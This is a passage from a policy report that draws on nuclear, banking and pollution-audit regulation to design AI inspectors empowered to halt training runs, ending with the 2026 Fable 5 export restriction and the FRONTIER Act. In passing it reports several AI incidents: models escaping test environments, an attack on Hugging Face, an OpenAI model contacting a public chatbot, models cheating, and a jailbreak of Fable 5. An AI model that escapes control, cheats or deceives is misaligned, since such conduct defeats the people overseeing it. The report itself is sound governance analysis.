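The Inspector General found that the NRC had allowed the delay "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy money. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Richard Meserve (2003) rejected the finding as incorrect. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to settle the matter.

Officials discussed the cost of a shutdown. The director told the Inspector General that it was right to consider a company's business case as long as safety came first, in line with the NRC's goal of reducing unnecessary burdens. FirstEnergy's president had told him that a shutdown before February would have a significant impact. Another senior official said staff had considered the large cost of a shutdown order, particularly if the inspection then found no cracks.

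According to GAO, FirstEnergy spent $23 million on replacement electricity during a 42-day refuelling in 2000, or about $550,000 a day. At that rate, keeping the reactor idle from 31 December to 16 February would have cost about $26 million. Idling all the chips in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip training run would cost almost nine times as much per day, so the head of an AI agency would probably face more pressure over each day of a halt than the NRC did.

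The shutdown that began in February lasted two years and cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. A shutdown order in December would have saved little of that money, because most of the damage had already occurred.

### How close the reactor came to an accident

FirstEnergy found the cavity on 7 March. It was about five inches long and went through all six inches of carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining, at most about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back the cooling water. The lining was not designed to do this, and it had bulged slightly and started to crack. NRC investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

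In May 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months after 16 February before the head failed. It warned that nobody knew exactly how fast the cracks and corrosion were growing. If the lower figure is right, FirstEnergy's original plan to run until 30 March would have shut the reactor down less than three weeks before the head failed. The compromise therefore added some safety margin, though less than the reviewers had wanted.

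A failed head would not necessarily have led to a meltdown. Jan Strassma, an NRC spokesman, told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that the emergency systems could have kept the reactor cool, though with difficulty. In the same broadcast, an expert from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had asked for the Inspector General's inquiry, doubted that such systems would work at most US plants. According to Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposed restarting the reactor, the NRC later made a preliminary finding that emergency cooling at Davis-Besse might not have worked properly.

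### The leadership's defence

Meserve replied to the Inspector General on behalf of all five commissioners. He wrote that the NRC considers the burden on a company only once it is satisfied that the public is adequately protected. He said the December date had never been fixed, because the August request let operators justify a later one, and FirstEnergy had done so. He added that the reactor would have been inspected even if the talks had failed, because staff had drafted the order and he had "no doubt" that the NRC would have issued it.

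He also argued that the staff had been right about the cracks. The February inspection found 24 of them in five nozzles. Only one ran around a nozzle, and it was little more than an inch long and did not go all the way through. None posed an immediate danger. Nobody making the decision had known about the corrosion, and Meserve called judging them by it "Monday-morning quarterbacking."

Responding to the charge that the NRC had demanded absolute proof, Meserve said the agency needed a known leak only to accuse FirstEnergy of breaking its licence, which banned any leak through the vessel or its head. He said the draft order rested on the wider ground that the reactor might not be safe enough. He admitted that the NRC should have written down its reasons sooner and made sure that both sides understood FirstEnergy's promises. He said the confusion over the operator had not affected the risk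 assessment.

Meserve has a good point about hindsight, since the same agreement would have looked like a sensible compromise if the vessel head had been sound. But the risk figure exceeded the NRC's own guideline before anyone knew about the corrosion, and at least one of the staff members whose agreement Meserve relied on says he did not agree to what Meserve claims.

The officials' accounts of the proof they needed are also hard to reconcile. The director told the Inspector General that he had never meant to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis for it. Meserve answered that no senior colleague remembered him raising such doubts. GAO believed officials had wanted direct proof of a leak, and called this a "Catch-22" because they could get that proof only by shutting down the reactor. Long thought the officials had misread the law. An order to inspect is a request for information,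 so he believed the agency could issue one based on evidence from similar reactors.

GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The agency refused, saying it had enough already.

### What the resident inspectors saw

The two resident inspectors at Davis-Besse could examine the plant, read FirstEnergy's reports and take concerns to their regional office. The licence also required FirstEnergy to shut down the reactor within 36 hours if anyone found a leak through the vessel or its head, so an inspector who could prove there was a leak would not have needed the authority to order a shutdown.

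Signs of a leak had been building up since 1998.

| Sign | What changed | Why nobody pursued it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unexplained loss of cooling water | Rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to 0.15–0.25, even after a repair in 1999 | The limit was 1 gallon a minute |
| Boric acid in the air coolers | 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001, where few had been necessary before | FirstEnergy made it routine maintenance |
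| Boric acid and rust in air-monitor filters | Clogged hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002, instead of lasting a month | NRC reports called the rust a distraction for plant staff |
| Rust-coloured acid on the vessel head | Visible in photographs from the 2000 refuelling | Inspectors expected FirstEnergy to clean it off |

A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the photographs to one of the resident inspectors. The inspector told GAO that he did not remember them but had probably seen them, and that he would not have thought them important. His colleague said much the same. FirstEnergy's paperwork falsely indicated that staff had cleaned the head before restarting the reactor. The company later estimated that the damaging leak released 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

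The resident inspectors gave the NRC's regional managers many accounts of leaking boric acid, but the managers did not send anyone to check during the 2000 refuelling, according to Collins (2004), in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*. The region was short of staff and busy with plants it considered worse, and Davis-Besse had a reputation as a good performer. The inspectors had also read a FirstEnergy report describing the corrosion but did not pass it on, so headquarters did not have it in November 2001. Collins, by then a deputy executive director of the NRC, called the problem at Davis-Besse an "institutional failure" by the agency.

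### Would a resident have stopped the reactor?

Before the discovery at Oconee, a resident inspector with stop authority would almost certainly not have used it. The inspectors thought the rust was only a cleaning problem, and every measurement they had was within its limit. Their trust in FirstEnergy may have been a mild form of regulatory capture, but poor training explains it at least as well. The NRC had known for years that boric acid could corrode a vessel head, yet the regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 refuelling had not seen the agency's warnings. The NRC has since trained its inspectors to recognise this corrosion.

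By November 2001 the best argument for a shutdown came from a comparison of Davis-Besse with six similar reactors by specialists at headquarters. A resident inspector who knew about that comparison and remembered the rust would have had a stronger case than anyone else at the NRC, but nobody connected the two pieces of evidence. An AI inspector posted to one company could likewise dismiss a warning sign as routine, as OpenAI's staff did with cheating by their models, unless somebody told the inspector what others were seeing at rival companies.

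If any of the three reviewers who voted for the order had had the authority to stop Davis-Besse, the reactor would probably have closed on 31 December and FirstEnergy would have found the cavity about seven weeks earlier. The vessel head did not fail in those weeks, so the practical gain would have been a larger margin of safety.

### Waiting for proof

According to GAO, the NRC issued only one order to shut an operating reactor in its first 28 years. That was in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, a clear case for a shutdown. The count makes the agency's leaders look more reluctant than they were, because operators often stop without an order, and a power that leaders rarely use can still make companies cooperate. Most of the 12 high-risk reactors stopped without an order in 2001, and the draft order led FirstEnergy to make its shutdown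 date six weeks earlier.

Leaders can also move quickly when they want to. After months of talks between FirstEnergy and his staff, the director telephoned the company and accepted its offer about two days later. That was fast enough for a crack that grows over months, but it would have been too slow for the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two days.

Requiring proof before a shutdown is less of a problem in pretraining than it was at Davis-Besse, where nobody could inspect the nozzles properly without shutting down the reactor. An evaluator can test a copy of a checkpoint while the training run continues, so an agency head who suspects that a model is becoming dangerous can ask for more evidence with little disruption. But once a model has escaped its test environment, there may be no proof that it is doing harm until the harm occurs.

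The Davis-Besse case cannot show how often agency leaders are wrong to refuse a halt. NRC officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. Investigators examined this one because of the cavity, and mentioned D.C. Cook's 19-day extension only in passing. When leaders rightly let a plant keep running, nothing happens, so nobody writes a report. To measure how often its leaders wrongly refuse a halt, an AI agency would have to record every halt that staff proposed and leaders refused, then check how each run turned out.

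## Bank examiners and factory auditors: capture by the inspected firm

It is unclear whether the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse were captured or only poorly trained. Banking and pollution control offer better evidence of how capture works. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stations examiners at the largest banks, and two frank reviews describe how it has supervised banks. In Gujarat, a state in western India, economists changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors of several hundred factories, then measured how the auditors' reports changed.

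### How an inspector drifts towards the firm

An inspector posted to an AI developer could be captured without being bribed. The inspector would depend on the company's engineers to explain the logs, and they could delay answering someone who had set their work back a week. After a few years, some of them would be friends. The inspector might also hope for a better-paid job at the company. Deferring to the engineers is often sensible because they know more and are usually right, so it is hard to notice when deference has gone too far.

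A private evaluator has one more reason to go easy on a company if the company pays for the work, as Anthropic pays for Accenture's.

These pressures need different remedies. For example, moving inspectors between companies interrupts friendships, but a new inspector depends even more on the engineers for information.

### Examiners at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York is one of 12 regional Reserve Banks, which supervise commercial banks under powers delegated by the Fed's Board of Governors. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, wanted to know what it had done wrong. He gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, unlimited access on condition that the results stayed secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

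Beim interviewed dozens of employees and finished his 27-page report in 2009. Several people told him that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and so looked less hard for problems and followed them up less forcefully. But much of the report concerned the examiners' superiors. Managers insisted on consensus and sent findings through layers of review that watered them down, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014). Examiners feared making a mistake or contradicting someone senior. Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture* reports that Beim later said staff who spoke out were "frequently hammered down".

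One supervisor had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job, according to a footnote quoted in CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). Three weeks is very little time to make close friends or angle for a job at the bank. The supervisor had more likely noticed the habits of the office, which new examiners picked up from their colleagues. New York Fed officials asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture", according to ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014). (ICBA is a trade body for small banks, which compete with the large ones.)

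Outsiders can't tell whether an examiner is staying quiet because a manager will weaken the finding or because the examiner has become lenient with the bank. A case at JPMorgan Chase is clearer. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by National Review, a visiting team of experts from across the Fed recommended a full examination of the bank's chief investment office in 2009, but the New York Fed, which was responsible for supervising the bank, never carried it out. In 2012 traders in that office lost about $6 billion.

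Beim urged the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined in 2011 as a specialist examiner on its team at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to soften this conclusion, according to the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained about 46 hours of her secret recordings. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. Segarra says it dismissed her for following Beim's recommendations, but the New York Fed denies this. The dispute was partly about what standard a policy must meet to count as one, since one of her superiors had pointed out that Goldman's code of conduct contained a section on conflicts of interest.

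A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding who was right about Goldman. The law she relied on protected people who reported a breach of a law or regulation, and the Fed's guidance on such policies was neither. AI inspectors would often have to judge something similarly informal, such as whether a company's monitoring is good enough. If the law protects them only when they report a broken rule, they could lose their jobs for using their judgement.

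The Fed meanwhile moved decisions about the largest banks from New York to Washington. In 2010 the Board set up a committee, with members from Washington and several Reserve Banks, to direct their supervision. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that the New York Fed had lost much of its authority as a result. The committee's members did not work beside the bankers and could compare several banks at once, which should help if the problem lies in the local office. But Beim had also complained of too many layers of review, and the move put decisions further from the examiners. The largest banks came under stricter laws at about the same time, so it is hard to tell what the move achieved.

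### Silicon Valley Bank

Pressure from Washington can also make examiners more cautious, as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) suggests. SVB served technology companies, and its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It held many long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day.

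The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review seven weeks later. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, admitted in the covering letter that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. They had seen many of the problems and had issued 54 formal findings since 2019, but 31 were still open when the bank failed.

| When | What examiners saw or did | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 and 2020 | Letters to the bank described weak risk management | Management kept its "satisfactory" rating |
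| 2020 and 2021 | Examiners identified weaknesses in how the bank handled interest rate risk | They issued no formal finding |
| 2021 | Staff told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems | Staff dropped it, believing that policymakers would not pursue it |
| November 2021 | The Fed issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash on demand | The liquidity rating stayed satisfactory |
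| August 2022 | Staff began work with the Board's lawyers on an agreement about management and liquidity | It was unfinished when the bank failed |
| November 2022 | Examiners issued a formal finding on interest rate risk | A planned downgrade was unfinished when the bank failed |

Superiors caused part of this delay. Staff repeatedly told the Federal Reserve reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of SVB's size in 2018, and the Board's leaders did not want examiners to apply the standards for large banks early. The August 2022 agreement was still unfinished more than six months later, according to American Banker's summary of a GAO study.

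The claim about pressure is hard to check. There was no written policy that staff should hold back, and the reviewers conceded that they could not easily judge how much the change in attitude had affected SVB. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog writes that the review's most interesting conclusions are also its "most nebulous". Barr had taken office in 2022, so blaming the earlier policy meant blaming his predecessor.

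The examiners also held back on their own initiative. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* records that management kept its satisfactory rating for 2018, 2019 and 2020, although examiners were already reporting weaknesses. They could have used their existing powers to issue a formal finding on interest rate risk in 2020, but they waited until late 2022. GAO found that staff at the San Francisco Fed, which supervised SVB, "generally accepted" the bank's own plans for correcting its faults. The staff were deferring to the firm's experts, apparently without orders from a superior.

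Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) offers a different explanation, that examiners had plenty of tools but focused on the wrong things. The list of open findings partly supports this. Of the 31 findings, 13 concerned computer systems and data, while only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates, the risks that brought the bank down. An AI inspector could similarly spend the week on faults in a company's paperwork and miss a dangerous training run.

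Reviewers at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington were no more alert. The San Francisco Fed formally decided large banks' ratings, but in practice Board staff had to agree to them. The same staff helped to grade the San Francisco Fed's supervision each year, which left them poorly placed to criticise lenient ratings they had agreed to. In 2022 they rated its work on large banks "Strong" and credited the team supervising SVB with superior ability.

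### Auditors whom the factories paid

The Fed cases can't separate the effects of pay, friendship and timid managers, because all three were present at once. The Gujarat experiments come closer to separating them. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about one day in each of three seasons, measures the factory's water and air pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

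Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper set of measurements would usually cost, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. They took all 473 eligible factories in two regions and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

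- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning. These "backchecks" usually came within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the backchecks earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

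Near the end of the second year the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Measure | Factory-paid auditors | Assigned auditors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings for airborne particles reported at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backchecks for airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
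| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Factory-paid auditors reported that 93 per cent of the factories were within the limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, which attract less attention than suspiciously low ones.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. Most of the bias therefore seems to have depended on how firms were hired and paid, not only on a few firms being dishonest.

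Factories responded to more honest reports by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.4. The estimate also depends heavily on a few very dirty factories, and shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

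The dirtiest factories cut pollution most because they were the most likely to be punished. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them.

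The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so we cannot tell how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise the start date. The study also provides little evidence about friendship, since an auditor who visits three days a year has little chance to make friends. It is strong evidence about private evaluators paid by the company they assess, but weaker evidence about a salaried official.

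### Extra inspections at random

The board also sends its own inspectors. At the same time, to test whether more visits would help, the economists doubled the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of factories (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The extra visits went to factories in that group at random, whether or not the board suspected them of anything.

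In an earlier working paper based on 10,000 dealings between factories and the board, Duflo and colleagues reported that the group became more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but its compliance rose only slightly. When the board chose where to inspect, it had concentrated on factories it expected to be dirty. Half the factories received fewer than one visit a year, while the worst might receive ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, they estimated that inspections the board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. They also found that a random visit imposed only about half the cost on a factory that an ordinary one did, because it was less likely to be to an extreme polluter.

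AI inspectors on a fixed schedule that covered every run equally often would likewise spend most of their time on harmless ones. But the Gujarat study measured the judgement of a regulator as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the official on site or someone at head office should choose what to inspect. It also found that the board knew little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI agency that let its inspectors choose which runs to review but gave them poor data would get only part of the benefit.

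Random checks worked much better on the auditors than on the factories. An auditor whose reading failed a backcheck risked losing pay or future work, while a random visit to a factory usually turned up a violation too small for the board to punish. That is a reason to let AI inspectors choose which runs to examine, but have a separate team recheck a random sample of the inspectors' decisions.

### A captured inspector or a captured superior

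An inspector captured by the company will not use the power to halt a run. If a superior has to approve each halt, a captured superior will block it. Suppose an inspector requests a halt for half of the dangerous runs, and a superior approves half of those requests. Only a quarter of the dangerous runs would then stop. If the inspector could act alone, half would stop.

If the inspector is alert and asks for a halt in 90 per cent of such cases, requiring the same superior's approval reduces the share halted to 45 per cent. This assumes that the superior is no more likely to approve a halt when the danger is obvious. But the inspector and the superior would probably both recognise a blatant escape, so requiring approval would do most harm when the danger is real but disputed, as it was at Davis-Besse.

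Requiring a superior's approval doesn't help if the inspector never requests a halt. A superior who receives the logs directly could start a halt without a request, but may simply accept the inspector's view, as the SVB ratings suggest.

Legal authority is also of little use to an inspector who expects to be punished for using it. Segarra's superiors did not need to overrule her formally, because the New York Fed could dismiss her. An AI inspector would need protection against dismissal or transfer for ordering a halt in good faith or refusing to lift one.

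### Moving inspectors between companies

Rotating examiners is the usual remedy for friendship and habit, and SVB's history shows both its benefit and its drawback. When the bank passed $100 billion in assets in early 2021, the Fed's rules required a new supervisory team, which took over fully that summer. The old team had rated the bank's liquidity as strong, but within about four months of the handover the Fed had issued six findings on it. The change of examiners may explain this, although the new team also worked under stricter rules.

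The handover had no proper plan. The new team was staffed only after the change, and the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* reports that it needed considerable time for its first assessments. The team also inherited the old ratings, which made the bank look well managed and made a downgrade harder to justify. A new AI inspector should probably read the logs before a predecessor's conclusions.

An inspector who needs six months to learn a company's systems spends a quarter of a two-year posting learning them, but only a tenth of a five-year posting. The longer posting also gives the inspector more time to form friendships with the company's staff. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to invest heavily in understanding a client, and AI training is a clear example. If each company had at least two inspectors on staggered terms, one could leave while another still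 knew the systems. Inspectors who had worked at several developers could also recognise warning signs they had seen elsewhere, though companies would worry about inspectors taking their secrets to other developers.

Rotation does not fix bad incentives. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory, and 29 per cent of readings were still falsely reported as within the limit. A replacement who also depends on the factory's goodwill has the same reason to be lenient. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* similarly criticises Beim for treating capture as a problem of management and neglecting its causes. Heritage wants to end the Fed's regulatory role, which goes well beyond the evidence, but the Gujarat results support looking at incentives before office culture.

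### Paying from a common pool

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund much like the one in Gujarat. Leading AI companies would each contribute, for example, 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They also want assessors to rotate, a protected way to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

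This would remove a company's power to replace an evaluator it dislikes, provided the company has no say in the fund's choices. The proposal would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so its founders would need to give up control early. If companies supply all the money, they could also jointly threaten to withdraw it. For officials who can halt a run, a compulsory levy would be a safer source of funding than voluntary contributions.

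Random assignment would be harder here than in Gujarat, where more audit firms wanted the work than the experiment could use. Few groups can study a frontier training run, and they have different skills. If the fund sent a network security group to look for deception in a model's reasoning, the group would be independent but less useful. The fund could instead draw at random from the two or three groups qualified for each task.

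Backchecks would be easier at AI developers than at factories, because pollution changes between visits, while a second team can read the same logs, including those from cases where the inspector decided against a halt. Accuracy pay is less suitable for halts, because they are rare and an inspector might hesitate to order one that could lower a bonus. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An agency could plant a harmless record of a network escape among real alerts and see which inspectors noticed.

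### Limits on shares and later jobs

Pooled funding doesn't stop an inspector from hoping to work for the company later. US law already makes senior bank examiners wait one year after leaving their post before taking a job at a bank they supervised. None of the Fed cases depended on a job offer, and the wider evidence is mixed. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of US bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs in periods of heavy enforcement. This is more consistent with banks hiring people who understand strict rules than with banks rewarding lenient regulators. It does not rule out favours in individual cases, and an AI company could have improper reasons to value an inspector's knowledge of its rivals' models.

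Restricting where inspectors can work after they leave would make recruitment harder in a field with few specialists. Suppose an inspector earns $200,000 and could earn $800,000 at a developer. A one-year unpaid ban would cost the inspector $800,000, or four years of public salary. If the agency paid the inspector's salary during the ban, its salary bill for a three-year posting would rise by a third, and the inspector would still receive $600,000 less than the developer offered. A permanent ban on working for any developer would deter most people with recent experience of frontier training.

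A narrower rule might bar inspectors for a year from working for companies they had inspected, but let them work for universities, evaluators or other developers. If inspectors rotated among the leading developers, of which there are only about five, the rule would be less effective at preserving their job options, because someone who had served at three could join only the other two.

The agency needs a separate rule for shareholdings. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who come from AI companies may hold shares they cannot sell for some time. Such assessors could profit if their former employer's run continued uninterrupted or a competitor's run was halted. The agency could keep them away from decisions about any developer until they had sold the shares, and have them train other inspectors in the meantime.

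## Secretaries, courts and the bills of 2026: who answers for a halt

Limits on the shares an inspector can hold and the jobs they can take later can help them judge a training run fairly, but they give the public no way to respond if the inspector judges badly. A political appointee is easier to hold to account because Congress can call a cabinet secretary to explain a halt, the president can dismiss the secretary, and voters can choose a different president. In June 2026, US officials of this rank forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. The models had already been trained, but the officials were acting against what they considered an urgent danger, as an official halting a training run would be.

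### The Fable 5 restriction

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection.

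Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

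The order followed about a day later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model without a government licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

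The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. The company's source described a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

Lutnick signed the letter, but several people shared the decision. Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was also involved. President Trump approved the step despite worrying that it could slow innovation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in BeInCrypto's *Amazon Warning Triggered Anthropic’s Shutdown of Claude Fable and Mythos Models*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* pointed out at the time that the government had not published the order or its reasons. Without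 them, the public had little basis for judging whether the officials known to be responsible deserved blame.

The known evidence for the order was thin. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all the models the company tested, including eight it names, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

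If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 was a false stop for this jailbreak, because an attacker could have used a weaker model instead. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in that result. Officials may also have had concerns beyond this jailbreak. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, and officials suspected that a South Korean company on Anthropic's list for Mythos had ties to China. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" about the release.

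The order did not stop any training, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But a similar order could interfere with a training run. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that, on a broad reading, companies might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain their AI systems. A company that relied on such employees might have to pause a run until it got them, even though nobody had ordered a halt.

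On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the controls to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. He lifted the rest on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. That agreement gave the department influence over future models without any new law.

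The cabinet secretary issued the order in a day, which is fast for that office, but lifting it took 18 days. In the earlier example of a 100,000-chip training run, 18 idle days would cost about $86 million.

### Who could challenge the order

Anthropic objected publicly but complied, and the only lawsuit that Mayer Brown reported came from a customer. Legion, a small company that makes AI tools for lawyers and employs people in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. It argued that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact" (quoted in Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). Legion dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the court did not rule on whether the order was lawful.

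There were good grounds to doubt the letter's legal basis. It relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had ever supported a ban on all foreign nationals. Commerce had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

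Winning in court would still have been hard. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Companies are left with narrower arguments, such as claims that the secretary exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. In a separate dispute, a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

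*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners because the White House had asked it to, without a formal order. This is close to the "government by phone call" that Leicht describes. When a company complies with an informal request, there is no order for it to challenge in court and no document for Congress to ask about.

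Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having such a power, but it wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several proposals before Congress are meant to create such a process, and some would also cover training.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed of these proposals, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. An order could therefore cover a training run, an evaluation like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, or copies in use inside the company. By default, the order would also apply to any model made by modifying the named model, so a company could not avoid it by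 retraining a checkpoint under a new name.

The secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending, foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

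- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

Under this bill, a model's escape would not by itself allow the secretary to halt a training run. In September, an OpenAI model reached a public chatbot and sent it 19 questions. Had the bill been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control, but the secretary could have halted the run only after finding that a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion was a material possibility. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways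 to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The definition of a frontier model leaves a smaller gap. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning run on a model already past this threshold is clearly covered. But a pretraining run planned for 3 × 10²⁶ operations would cross the threshold only a third of the way through, and until then the company could argue that no frontier model existed. This matters little for safety, since pretraining rarely needs an urgent halt, but Congress could avoid the argument by counting the operations a company plans to use.

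The secretary would normally warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent, and would have to explain why in writing. The secretary would then issue a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the company received it. The order would lapse after at most 45 days, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. To continue the halt, the secretary would have to make a written finding with reasons and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding.

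One provisional and one final order could stop a run for 135 days, which would cost $648 million in the 100,000-chip example. To limit this risk, the bill requires every order to state the conditions for lifting it. The secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met, and must answer a company's application to lift it within 14 days. The company can also ask for an expedited hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. After that, it can go to the federal courts in Washington.

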